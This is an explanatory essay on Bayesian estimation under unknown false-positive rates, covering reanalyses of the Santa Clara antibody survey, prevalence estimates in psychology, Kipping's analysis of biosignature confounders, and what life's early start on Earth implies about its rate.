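### Laboratories that disagree

On 27 April the Stanford team released a revised report with much more information about the test. It now had 13 studies of specificity, with 16 false positives among 3,324 samples, and three studies of sensitivity. The new estimate was 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) before weighting and 2.8% after.

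If the test's specificity was the same in every study, the new data put the false-positive rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%, or 9 to 26 false positives in the survey, so the 50 positives could not all have been false. Gelman, in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), pooled the counts in the same way and found a prevalence of 0.7% to 1.9%, almost the same as the team's interval.

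But the results varied across the 13 studies. Seven found no false positives in 2,412 samples. Four small ones found 11 false positives in 341 samples, a rate of 3.2%. At that rate, the Santa Clara survey would have produced about 107 false positives, more than twice the total number of positives it found. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, who used no priors and found that the counts were incompatible with a constant specificity. When he let the specificity vary, he couldn't reject a prevalence of zero.

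Nobody knew which of the 13 studies the Santa Clara test most resembled, so Gelman and Carpenter used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own specificity and sensitivity. The log-odds of the specificities follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, and the log-odds of the sensitivities follow another. The Santa Clara test's own log-odds are one more draw from each distribution.

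The standard deviation describes how much laboratories differ. If it is zero, they are all alike and we can add up their counts, as the Stanford team did. If it is large, results from other laboratories are a poor guide to Santa Clara. The studies provide some information about the standard deviation, but the model also needs a prior for it.

### The broad prior that allowed 16%

Gelman and Carpenter first tried a prior they considered weak. For each standard deviation, they used the right half of a bell curve centred on zero with a scale of 1. If a typical sensitivity is 80%, which has log-odds of 1.4, a standard deviation of 1 would put about two thirds of laboratories' sensitivities between 60% and 92%. The prior also allows larger differences if the data support them. They kept the flat prior on the prevalence and used broad priors for the two means.

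The table compares the results with those of the simpler models.

| Data and assumption about laboratories | Median prevalence | 95% interval for prevalence | 95% interval for the test's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, all the same | 1.1% | 0% to 1.8% | 76% to 90% |
| Revised report, all the same | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.9% | 76% to 88% |
| Revised report, weak prior on differences | 1.6% | 0% to 16% | 6.5% to 100% |
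| Revised report, stronger prior on differences | 1.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% | 62% to 96% |

The model allows a prevalence of 16%, even though only 1.5% of the participants tested positive, because the test might have missed nine out of ten infected people. Only three studies had measured the sensitivity, and three measurements give very little information about how much laboratories differ. The weak prior gives a 5% chance that the standard deviation is above 2. If it were 2, about one laboratory in six would have a sensitivity below 35%.

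Gelman and Carpenter did not believe that the test could be that bad, so they reduced the scale of the prior from 1 to 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.3, about two thirds of laboratories have sensitivities between 78% and 87%. The upper limit on the prevalence fell from 16% to 2.1%. They also tried many other scales. The median prevalence hardly changed, but the upper limit was reasonable only if the scale for the sensitivity was 0.5 or less. A broad prior on differences in specificity did not make the upper limit unreasonable, because 13 studies had measured specificity.

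People would usually call a scale of infinity uninformative in this model, but it would have made the problem worse. A scale of zero gives the Stanford team's method, which appears to need no prior but assumes that laboratories never differ. Gelman and Carpenter argue that the only way to avoid the prior's influence is to "sweep it under the rug" with an assumption of that kind.

Gelman and Vehtari measured this influence by making the priors on the average sensitivity and specificity slightly stronger or weaker, then doing the same to the survey data. With the weak prior on differences between laboratories, the first change affected the estimated prevalence about ten times as much as the second.

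The stronger prior also goes somewhat against the little evidence available. The three studies found sensitivities of 92%, 73% and 71%. After allowing for chance, this suggests a standard deviation of about 0.75, although an estimate from three studies is very rough. The stronger prior gives only about a 1% chance to a standard deviation that large. Other knowledge could have ruled out the implausible values. In the comments on his post, Gelman wrote that other surveys made him fairly sure the prevalence was below 10%, but he left this out because the debate was about what the Stanford data showed by themselves.

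The lower limit was close to zero under both priors, because the specificity in Santa Clara could have been closer to that of the four worst studies than the seven best. Another reanalysis, cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, gave a range of 0.27% to 3.21%. The same paper found that the chance that a person with a positive result had been infected could be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

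Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with both the claim of 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases and a prevalence near zero. In his column, Gelman stressed that weak evidence for a claim doesn't make it false. The Stanford team could have admitted that their data allowed almost any low prevalence, then given their other reasons for believing in a higher one.

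### When researchers set the false-positive rate themselves

A false-positive rate of 5% would have made the Santa Clara survey useless. Psychologists can work with that rate because they know what it is and they are often looking for common things.

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, estimate what share of people show some effect, such as a change in brain activity when they see a picture. Each participant repeats the task many times, so the researchers can run a separate statistical test on each person. They choose the significance level, usually 5%, and that is the rate at which people without the effect test positive. If k of n participants test positive and the significance level is α, the estimated prevalence is

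(k/n − α) / (1 − α)

This is the correction formula from the antibody survey, with a specificity of 1−α and a sensitivity of 100%. No real experiment detects every effect, so Ince and colleagues estimate only the share of people who would show a *detectable* effect in the same experiment. That share is a minimum for the share who have the effect.

If 24 of 30 participants test positive, the formula gives 79%. Ince and colleagues use a flat prior on the prevalence, and their 96% interval runs from 61% to 91%. They chose 96% to remind readers that the choice of level is arbitrary. Switching to a Jeffreys prior on the positive rate would raise the expected prevalence by only about one percentage point.

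The flat prior distorts the estimate little here because 24 positives are far more than the one or two that chance would produce. If only two of the 30 had tested positive, the formula would give 1.8%, but the expected prevalence under the flat prior would be about 6%. A flat prior can still distort the estimate when the effect is rare, even if the false-positive rate is known.

The method also relies on the rate really being 5%. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* recommends checking the test's assumptions or using a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the data. Researchers can also shuffle the labels on a participant's trials, which removes any real effect, and count how often the test still finds one. They can do this thousands of times for each participant, while the Stanford team had only a limited number of blood samples that other laboratories had tested.

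### The published survey and later ones

The Stanford team kept its main estimates in the final version of the paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021). It put prevalence at 1.2% before weighting and 2.8% after, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.2% for the weighted figure. The weights included age, which the first report had left out. The weighted estimate implies 53,000 infections, or about 44 times the 1,200 confirmed cases, and the unweighted one implies 23,000, or about 19 times. The team concluded, more mildly than in the first report, that the virus was "likely more widespread" than the case count indicated.

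The final version used 14 studies of specificity and gave an interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. That is about as narrow as the interval we get by pooling all the samples as if the laboratories were identical, so it doesn't answer the objection that they differed. The critics were right that the 13 studies in the revised report disagreed by more than chance would explain, although Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, a defence of John Ioannidis, one of the survey's authors, called their statistical argument absurd.

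Other researchers dealt with false positives more simply, by retesting the positive samples. Ng, Goldgof and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood*, tested 1,000 people who gave blood around the San Francisco Bay Area in early spring 2020. Four were positive, but three of them were negative on two other kinds of test. This lowered the estimate from 0.4% to 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.56%. One of 387 hospital patients who had come in for other reasons was also positive. Blood banks turn away people with symptoms, so the donors may have had fewer infections than the public, but the results make a prevalence of several percent in the region less likely.

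*Seroprevalence of Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in 10 Sites in the United States* reports a larger survey, which tested blood from 16,025 people. It put the prevalence in the Bay Area at 1.0% in late April, three weeks after the Stanford team's tests. Across the ten sites, there were 6 to 24 times as many infections as reported cases. This supports the Stanford team's view that official counts missed most infections, but suggests that their estimate of 50 to 85 times was too high. The comparison isn't exact, because testing expanded during the spring and the places had different outbreaks.

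The results for the Bay Area also varied. *Citywide serosurveillance of the initial SARS-CoV-2 outbreak in San Francisco* reports that 192 of 4,735 patients in the city, or 4.1%, had positive samples between late March and late June. All these surveys used blood from donors or patients. The journal version of the San Francisco study notes that nobody had yet tested a random sample of the Bay Area's population, so there was no reliable figure to compare the Stanford estimate with.

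Researchers in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, came closer to a random sample in August 2020. They tested members of 727 households, some chosen at random, and used a second test to confirm the results. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* estimates that 3.9% of residents had antibodies, about five times the share that official case counts implied. It also estimates that 0.8% of infections were fatal, four to seven times the rate implied by the first Santa Clara report.

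## Signs of life on other planets when the false-positive rate is unknown

The laboratories behind the Santa Clara survey could measure the test's false-positive rate on blood from people who had never had the virus. Astronomers looking for life can't do the same, because nobody has a collection of Earth-like planets known to be lifeless. They look for biosignatures, gases or other signals that living things produce, but chemistry or geology can produce some of the same signals. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, calculates that if we know neither how common life is nor how often something else mimics it, and use flat priors for both, a survey would need positive results from all of 12,366 planets to provide strong evidence of life.

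### Phosphine on Venus

One of Kipping's examples is phosphine, a gas made of phosphorus and hydrogen. In 2020 researchers proposed it as a biosignature with "no known abiotic false positives on terrestrial planets". Later that year, Jane Greaves and colleagues reported about 20 parts per billion of it on Venus. *Phosphine on Venus Cannot be Explained by Conventional Processes* (2020) argued that known chemistry couldn't account for it. Other researchers soon suggested non-living sources, such as volcanic minerals and reactions driven by sunlight.

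Phosphine in Venus's clouds is an ambiguous sign of life. According to *Prediction of sulphate hazes in the lower Venus atmosphere* (2025), no known non-living source makes enough phosphine to explain the reports, but there may be no phosphine at all. Space Daily's *Scientists reported phosphine in Venus's clouds in 2020* (2026) describes how critics attributed the original signal to instrument errors or sulphur dioxide. Later observations with far more data found the signal again, but many of the same researchers made them.

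*Confidence of Life Detection* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2023) sets phosphine aside for this reason, and its other examples are better. Astronomers once knew of no way for oxygen to build up in a planet's atmosphere without life, but now know several. In 1996 a team argued that a Martian meteorite had a combination of features that only microbes could explain. Over the next 26 years, other researchers gradually found explanations that didn't need microbes.

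### The argument for diffuse priors

Let f be the share of planets with a biosignature made by life, and C the probability that a confounder produces the same signal on a planet. Confounders include processes nobody has thought of, so Kipping argues that we can't justify a strong prior on C. He uses diffuse priors for both.

He also argues that strong priors reduce what we can learn. The information gained from an experiment is

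∫ posterior(f) × log(posterior(f)/prior(f)) df

If someone is certain of f in advance, the posterior equals the prior, so the log is zero and they learn nothing from the experiment. If 25 planets all test negative, the gain is 3.3 bits with a flat prior on f, but only 0.0004 bits with a Beta(1, 1000) prior, under which about one planet in a thousand is expected to have life.

But a large gain can also come from a bad prior. Someone who starts with a Beta(10, 1) prior expects life on 91% of planets, and gains 15.5 bits from the same survey because they were so wrong. The formula measures how far beliefs move, whether or not they become more accurate. If we ignore good evidence about f before an experiment, we may learn more from the experiment but know less at the end. The argument works best for C, where we have little good evidence to ignore.

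### Nine planets without a signal, or 12,366 with one

Kipping assumes that the telescope never makes a mistake, so real surveys would do worse than his results. A planet tests negative only if neither life nor a confounder produces the signal, which has probability

q = (1−f)(1−C)

If k of N planets test positive, the likelihood is proportional to (1−q)ᵏqᴺ⁻ᵏ.

The Bayes factor for no life is the probability of the data if f is zero divided by their probability if f has a flat prior from 0 to 1. Kipping counts a factor of 10 either way as strong evidence.

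If f is zero, the probability of a positive depends only on C. A flat prior on C then makes every number of positives from 0 to N equally likely, each with probability 1/(N+1).

If f also has a flat prior, q is the product of two independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is −ln q, so the probability of k positives is

N!/(k!(N−k)!) × ∫(1−q)ᵏqᴺ⁻ᵏ(−ln q) dq = (H(N+1) − H(N−k))/(N+1)

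where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Dividing 1/(N+1) by this gives

Bayes factor for no life = 1/(H(N+1) − H(N−k))

If none of N planets tests positive, the Bayes factor against life is N+1, so nine planets are enough to reach 10, the threshold for strong evidence. If every planet tests positive, the Bayes factor in favour of life is the harmonic number H(N+1), which grows only logarithmically with N. It is 3.9 for 25 planets, roughly the number that NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might survey, and reaches 10 at 12,366 planets. It grows so slowly because a confounder rate near 100% explains an unbroken run of positives just as well as life on nearly every planet does.

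The result for nine planets is weaker evidence for no life than the Bayes factor of 10 suggests, because that figure depends on the flat prior on f. Like a drug trial that finds no side effects, the result is mainly evidence against a high prevalence, which is likely under the flat prior. With a log-uniform prior on f that goes down to one in ten billion, the Bayes factor would be only 1.1. That prior is closer to the one Kipping and Lewis used for technological species.

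The same problem affects Kipping's example of a search for Dyson spheres, structures that a civilisation might build around a star to collect its light. About 11,000 of 320,000 infrared sources looked roughly like Dyson spheres. His formula gives a Bayes factor of 29 against any of them being real, before anyone has examined the candidates. Under the flat prior, the expected share of stars with Dyson spheres is half, so finding candidates around only 3% counts as evidence against them. The researchers who did the search examined the candidates and reduced the list to seven, which is much better evidence about whether any are real.

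Jeffreys priors on f and C make a detection even harder. Kipping estimates that it would take 4.4 × 10¹³ planets, all testing positive. His approximation of the Bayes factor for life, (ln N)/π, leaves out a constant. A more accurate version, (ln N + 4.7)/π, lowers the requirement to about 4 × 10¹¹ planets, which is still roughly one for every star in the Galaxy.

### Expecting most planets to test positive

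Flat priors on f and C together imply that a planet has a 3/4 chance of testing positive, so they are less neutral than they may seem. Kipping noticed this by checking the prior predictive distribution, which describes the data the priors predict before any are collected. For 25 planets, the priors give a 15% chance that all test positive and a 0.15% chance that none do.

Even if 15 of 25 planets test positive, the Bayes factor slightly favours no life, because the model with life predicts about 19 positives.

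To fix this, Kipping looked for a prior that makes every number of positives equally likely, as Bayes may have done in his essay. This requires q to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −ln q then has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Since q is a product, its log is a sum:

−ln q = −ln(1−f) − ln(1−C)

Kipping gives −ln(1−f) and −ln(1−C) each a gamma distribution with shape ½ and scale 1. The shapes of independent gamma variables with the same scale add, so the sum has shape 1, which makes it an exponential variable. Converting back gives f and C each the density 1/√(−π ln(1−x)), which he calls the "uniform-outcomes" prior.

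With this prior, strong evidence of absence takes 99 planets instead of nine. Strong evidence of life takes 6.7 × 10¹³ planets, or about 4 × 10¹³ if we include the next term in his approximation.

However, the two shapes don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to 1. We could use 0.9 for life and 0.1 for confounders. Every number of positives would still be equally likely, but we would expect life on 46% of planets and confounders on only 7%. Two positives from two planets would then be strong evidence of life. The enormous number of planets therefore comes from treating life and confounders the same way, since making the outcomes equally likely doesn't determine how many planets we need.

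### Limiting the confounder rate

High confounder rates are less of a problem if we know what they are. If we knew that C was exactly 90%, 34 planets that all tested positive would be strong evidence of life. We could also set an upper limit on C and use a flat prior below it. The table shows how many planets we would need in each case, assuming they all test positive and f has a flat prior.

| Assumption about C | Planets needed |
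|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 5 |
| Exactly 90% | 34 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 90% | 14 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 99% | 83 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 99.9% | 461 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 99.99% | 2,165 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 12,366 |

A flat prior gives only a 0.1% chance that C is above 99.9%, but excluding that possibility reduces the number of planets required from 12,366 to 461. Kipping finds it hard to imagine how anyone could defend a limit of 99.9% over one of 99.99%, and concludes that we should keep the full range of C.

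But a small amount of evidence about C would remove most of this problem. Suppose one planet known to be lifeless tests negative. The density of C then changes from flat to 2(1−C). The probability that N survey planets all test positive is now 2/((N+1)(N+2)) without life and 2/(N+2) if f has a flat prior. The Bayes factor for life is therefore N+1, so we need nine positive planets instead of 12,366. With two lifeless planets that test negative, we need four.

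This works only if the lifeless planets have the same confounder rate as the survey planets. We could use Venus and Mars for some signals, if we assume they are lifeless, but they are quite different from Earth. Kipping rejects comparison groups of uninhabitable planets because their chemistry would be different. That is a good objection, but it means the figure of 12,366 planets also depends on a strong assumption, that we can learn nothing about the others from any lifeless planet we can study.

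### A strong prior or a signal that only life can produce

Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022), in *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis*, argue that a confident detection requires either a strong prior belief in life on the planet or a signal with no false positives. Suppose life always produces the signal, and let P be the prior probability that a particular planet has life. After we see the signal, the probability of life is

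P/(P + (1−P)C)

If the false-positive rate, C, is 10%, we need to be 66% sure that a planet has life before seeing the signal to be 95% sure afterward. If C is 0.1%, starting at 2% is enough. We need some reason to think that C is small, but the signal doesn't have to be perfect.

Kipping compares using a strong prior to experimenters' tendency to find what they expect. That is a fair criticism of a prior based on optimism, but Foote and colleagues want scientists to learn about life's origins from experiments. If laboratories repeatedly produced living systems under conditions like those on a young planet, it would be reasonable to use those results to set the prior.

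A signal with no plausible confounder is easier to imagine for technology than for microbes. Kipping's example is a laser that flashes the first 100 digits of π in binary. Some researchers think large amounts of very complex molecules would also be unambiguous evidence of life, but detecting them requires a mass spectrometer, which the Habitable Worlds Observatory won't have.

*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), an earlier paper by Kipping and Wright, compares using aliens to explain anomalies with the "God of the gaps" argument, in which people credit God with whatever science can't yet explain. It also shows that we can't establish alien life to a chosen level of confidence unless we think an undiscovered natural explanation is sufficiently unlikely.

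### Splitting the planets into two groups

Kipping's own solution is to compare two groups of planets that have the same confounder rate but may differ in how common life is. If nearly every planet in one group tests positive and hardly any in the other do, a high confounder rate can't explain the positives in the first group, because it would also produce many in the second.

He divides 24 planets into two groups of 12 and gives flat priors to C and to the share with life in each group. Each group can have 0 to 12 positives, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible outcomes, and 40 of them (24%) are strong evidence of life. If no planets in one group test positive, the evidence is strong only if at least eight in the other do. If the results are 12 and 0, the Bayes factor for life is about 33,000. With 76 planets, more than half of the possible outcomes are strong evidence of life.

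Even if the model with life is correct, the chance of a strong detection is only about 10%, which is the total probability of the 40 outcomes under Kipping's priors. This is lower than the 24% because the outcomes aren't equally likely. The flat priors give more probability to outcomes with many positives in both groups, which don't help to tell life from confounders.

We can use the same 40 outcomes to test how much the method relies on a shared confounder rate. Suppose none of the 24 planets has life. If C is the same in both groups, the chance of a false "strong detection" is 0.4%. But if each group has an independent confounder rate with a flat prior, all 169 outcomes are equally likely, so the chance is 40/169, or 24%.

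It is hard to find two groups of planets that differ in how common life is but not in how common confounders are. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing Earth-mass planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on the surface, with those that share the zone with similar planets. If rocks can carry microbes between neighbouring planets, life should be more common in the second group. He sees no obvious reason for the confounder rate to differ.

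He also admits several problems with the idea. Astronomers don't know how many nearby stars have two such planets, and they could easily put a planet in the wrong group because the edges of the habitable zone are uncertain. If microbes rarely travel between planets, the groups will have similar amounts of life and the comparison will show nothing.

There are also general reasons to doubt that the confounder rate would be the same from one planet to another. *Life on the Edge* (2025) argues that both the false-positive rate and the prior probability of life depend on a planet's circumstances. *Phosphine on Venus Cannot be Explained by Conventional Processes* calls the assessment of false positives "highly planet-specific". A neighbouring planet could also matter, because planets that orbit close together around a small star can heat each other's interiors through tides, which can cause volcanic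 activity.

Kipping mentions that a more complex model could let the two confounder rates differ but draw both from a common distribution. Gelman and Carpenter treated the laboratories in the antibody survey this way, and their prior largely determined the upper limit on prevalence. With only two groups of planets and no direct measurement of C in either, the prior would matter at least as much.

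### Explanations nobody has thought of

Vickers and colleagues doubt that we should put any number on the false-positive probability, which is the probability that a lifeless planet would give a signal we associate with life. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a planet has life, and we then detect a signal that life would certainly produce. If we set the false-positive probability at 50% because we have no idea what it is, the chance of life rises to 18%. If we instead allow anything from 0% to 100%, the chance of life could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

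They argue that our confidence should depend on how thoroughly scientists have looked for non-living explanations. Ruling out every known explanation means little if people have only just started looking, but a lot if many teams have searched for decades. The Confidence of Life Detection scale, which runs from 1 to 7, doesn't distinguish between these situations. A signal can reach level 4 once scientists have shown that all *known* non-living sources are implausible, however few they have considered.

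This is also a weakness of a permanently flat prior on C. If chemists spent 50 years trying to produce a signal without life and failed, we should be more confident that life caused it. Kipping's calculation doesn't account for that work unless someone changes the prior, and the size of that change is hard to determine because nobody knows how many explanations remain to be found.

Vickers and colleagues recommend the language used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A committee considers the evidence and how much experts agree, then reports a level such as "low confidence" or "high confidence". Sometimes it would report that it is too early to say. Reporting confidence this way avoids false precision, but experts can agree and still overlook the same explanation. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that astrobiologists may be too confident, and suggest involving historians and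 philosophers who know about earlier mistakes.

*The science case for an in-situ measurement platform in the Venus clouds* (2026) proposes sending a mass spectrometer into the clouds to measure phosphine and other phosphorus compounds directly. The results could settle whether phosphine is there, or reveal a non-living chemical source that nobody has considered.

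## The early start of life on Earth

Earth is the only planet known to have life, and geologists know roughly when that life began. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, gives the main dates. Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed microfossils are 3.465 billion years old, and a more controversial chemical trace of life is about 4.1 billion years old. This early start might suggest that life begins easily in the right conditions, because an unlikely event would probably have taken longer.

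### Winning the lottery early

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, compared the origin of life to a daily lottery with unknown odds. A gambler who wins within a few days has some evidence that the odds are good. But observers exist only on planets where life began, so our sample includes only winners. They therefore considered only gamblers who had won by some deadline, and asked what we can infer about the odds if one of them, chosen at random, won early.

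In their main example, one "day" is 600 million years, a rough upper limit on how long life took to appear after the last impact that could have sterilised Earth. Let q be the chance that life starts on a similar planet within one day. If we consider only planets where life starts within two days, the chance that it started on the first is

q / (1 − (1−q)²) = 1/(2−q)

With a flat prior on q, there is a 95% chance that q is above 7%. The chance that life starts within two days is then above 13%, the figure Lineweaver and Davis report for planets older than about a billion years.

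Most of this result comes from the prior. The formula gives 1/2 when q is close to zero and 1 when q is one, so an early start can't favour one value of q over another by more than a factor of two. The flat prior alone gives a 95% chance that life starts within two days on at least 9.75% of planets. Adding the evidence of life's early start on Earth raises the 9.75% only to 13%.

Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, objected that a flat prior on a probability almost ignores the possibility that it is one in a billion, and thought that something like the Haldane prior would describe our ignorance better. His own calculation used a log-uniform prior on the average time that life takes to start. Once this time is much longer than the age of the Earth, increasing it further hardly changes what we should expect to see, so the likelihood levels off above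 zero and the posterior has infinite weight on extremely long waits. Brewer concluded that if life is extraordinarily rare, we were "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to find an early start.

Lineweaver and Davis also pointed out that the early date could be useless for estimating q. If heat from asteroid impacts helped to start life, life could start only while the impacts continued. Life would then have started early on every inhabited planet, whatever the value of q.

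### Why observers might always find an early start

The physicist Brandon Carter raised a more general problem in 1983. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, life has to start early on any planet where intelligent observers eventually appear. An early start could therefore be normal for planets with such observers even if it is very unusual among all planets with life.

Kipping (2025) gives a numerical example in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter). Suppose it always takes 3.7 billion years for the first life to evolve into people who can date rocks. By one estimate, the brightening Sun will end complex life on Earth in about 0.9 billion years, so life had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for such people to evolve in time. The oceans formed 4.4 billion years ago, so a start 3.7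 billion years ago is close to the middle of the possible range, 4.4 to 2.8 billion years ago.

Lineweaver and Davis answered this by arguing that the selection effect excludes a recent start, but not a slow one. If life had started a billion years later, people would have evolved a billion years later and found themselves on an older Earth. This argument works only if Earth stays habitable long enough. If Earth has 0.9 billion habitable years left, a delay of a billion years would have been slightly too long. A newer estimate that Kipping cites is 1.8 billion years, which is long enough. So the size of the selection effect depends partly on a forecast of Earth's climate.

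Flambaum, in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*, drew a different conclusion from the same dates. Suppose that humans could evolve only after a series of very unlikely steps. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, the steps come at roughly equal intervals on average, however unlikely each one is. With about ten steps, the first takes around a tenth of the available time. Flambaum therefore took life's early start as a sign that evolution had about ten crucial steps, and thought we could learn hardly anything about other planets from it.

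Carter also argued that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve, on average, than a star lasts. It took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion. Evolution and stars work in unrelated ways, so it would be a coincidence if the average time for intelligence to evolve were close to a star's lifetime. If the average is much longer, however, the few planets where intelligence does evolve will usually produce it late, as Earth did. Lineweaver and Davis thought this fitted well with their own result, since microbes could be common and intelligence rare. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) reports an objection by the astrophysicist Mario Livio that the two timescales may be linked, for example through the build-up of oxygen in a planet's atmosphere.

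### A factor of 15 at most

*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2012) includes the selection effect in a simple model. The model treats the start of life as a Poisson process, meaning that life has a constant chance of starting in any short period while conditions are suitable. If λ is the average number of times life would start in a billion years, the probability that it starts at least once within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt).

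Let a be the longest that life could have taken to start on Earth, given the earliest evidence of it. Let b be the longest that it could have taken while still leaving enough time for us to evolve by now. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where life started within b, so the likelihood is the probability that it started within a, given that it started within b:

(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

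Nobody knows a or b precisely, so Spiegel and Turner tried several values. The table shows three of their scenarios, with times in billions of years.

| Scenario | Longest life could have taken (a) | Longest it could have taken for us to be here (b) | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |

In all three scenarios, Earth became suitable for life half a billion years after it formed. In the optimistic scenario, life appeared within the next 200 million years and intelligence needs at least a billion years to evolve. In the conservative one, intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years, which left little time for life to start. Spiegel and Turner stress that no direct evidence supports the hypothetical scenario, in which life started within 10 million years.

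The ratio b/a is the most that the early start can favour a high rate over a low one. In the optimistic scenario, if λ is one in a million, the probability that life starts within 0.2 billion years is 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability that it starts within 3 billion years is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood of 1/15. If λ is 10⁻²⁰ instead, the probabilities are 2 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the likelihood is still 1/15 because the rate cancels out. If λ is very high, life almost always starts within both periods, and the likelihood is 1.

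If life is extremely rare, its early start on Earth is about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin, and it would be no more surprising if life were a trillion times rarer. We therefore can't use the early start to distinguish one very low rate from another, and the relative weights we give those rates depend only on the prior.

### Three priors for the rate of life

Spiegel and Turner compared three priors, all with a maximum rate of 1,000 per billion years: one flat in λ, one log-uniform, and one flat in 1/λ, the average time life takes to start. The second and third also need a minimum rate. For the log-uniform prior, the table includes a minimum of 10⁻³ and also 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²², which correspond roughly to life starting once in our galaxy and once in the observable universe. The table shows the probability, calculated from their formula for the optimistic scenario, that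 λ is below 1, meaning that life takes more than a billion years to start on average.

| Prior | Before using the early start | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform, minimum 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| Log-uniform, minimum 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| Log-uniform, minimum 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| Flat in 1/λ, minimum 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Someone who starts with the first prior is almost certain that life starts quickly, and someone who starts with the last is almost certain that it doesn't. The early start barely changes either view. Spiegel and Turner preferred the log-uniform prior, under which the evidence makes a difference. They reported 12% for the version with a minimum of 10⁻³, slightly more than the 9% the formula gives.

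Even with this prior, lowering the minimum makes a long wait for life much more plausible. With a minimum of 10⁻²², there is still a 32% chance that the average wait is more than a trillion years, about 70 times the age of the universe. In the conservative scenario, the early start hardly changes the log-uniform prior either.

A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence, because we could have existed without one nearby. Suppose that Mars was habitable for half a billion years and had the same λ as Earth. Life would have had about a one in two million chance of starting there if λ were one in a million, but only a 5 × 10⁻²¹ chance if λ were 10⁻²⁰. The rate no longer cancels out, so finding that life had started independently on Mars would be strong evidence against very low rates.

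Spiegel and Turner's model assumes that all Earth-like planets have the same λ. If λ varies between planets, observers are more likely to live on planets where it is unusually high, so Earth could be a poor guide to the average planet.

### Estimating life and intelligence together

Spiegel and Turner had to choose how long intelligence takes to evolve. In his 2020 paper, Kipping instead used Earth's history to estimate both the rate at which life starts and the rate at which intelligence evolves. He wanted a result that people with very different priors could accept, so he compared the extreme case where life starts almost immediately with one where it starts so slowly that it would hardly ever appear before the planet became uninhabitable.

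Let T be the time during which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years from the first oceans to the end of plant life. Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. If life and intelligence are both very slow to arise, all combinations of the two waiting times that fit within T are about equally likely. On a graph of one waiting time against the other, these combinations fill a triangle of area T²/2. The combinations that match Earth's record fill a square of area t², so the probability of a match is 2t²/T².

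If life starts almost immediately but intelligence is still very slow, then intelligence is equally likely to appear at any point within T. The probability of a match is t/T. Dividing this by the previous probability gives

Bayes factor for fast life = T/(2t)

The undisputed microfossils give a factor of about 2.8, and the older chemical trace gives 8.7. These are minimums because a faster rate for intelligence only increases the factor. (Kipping uses a slightly different formula when t is large, but it makes almost no difference here.) When Kipping averaged over the possible rates using a Jeffreys prior, he got 3.1 and 9.5. If we started out thinking fast and slow life were equally likely, the odds would be at least 3 to 1 in favour of fast life, even with the younger microfossils.

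The same analysis slightly favours the view that intelligence is rare, with odds of about 3 to 2. These odds compare a very low rate of intelligence with the average over all possible rates. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, so it can't usually evolve quickly, but Earth's history doesn't show whether that time was typical or lucky.

### The earliest ancestor and odds of 13 to 1

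By 2025 Kipping had an earlier date for life, because researchers had estimated that the last universal common ancestor, the most recent organism from which everything alive today descends, lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They compared genes that had duplicated before this ancestor lived, and used fossils to calibrate the rate of genetic change. The new date reduces t to about 0.2 billion years and raises the minimum Bayes factor to 13, above the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence.

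Kipping tested this result in several ways. With 1.8 billion years of habitable time left instead of 0.9, the factor is 15. If we make no assumption about when Earth will become uninhabitable, it is at least 11.3. Even if an unknown civilisation had existed 535 million years ago, when complex animals were first spreading, the factor would be at least 10.0. If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, the factor could fall to 9. Kipping dismisses the idea that life came from another star. He estimates that an interstellar object hits Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly every such object would have to carry life.

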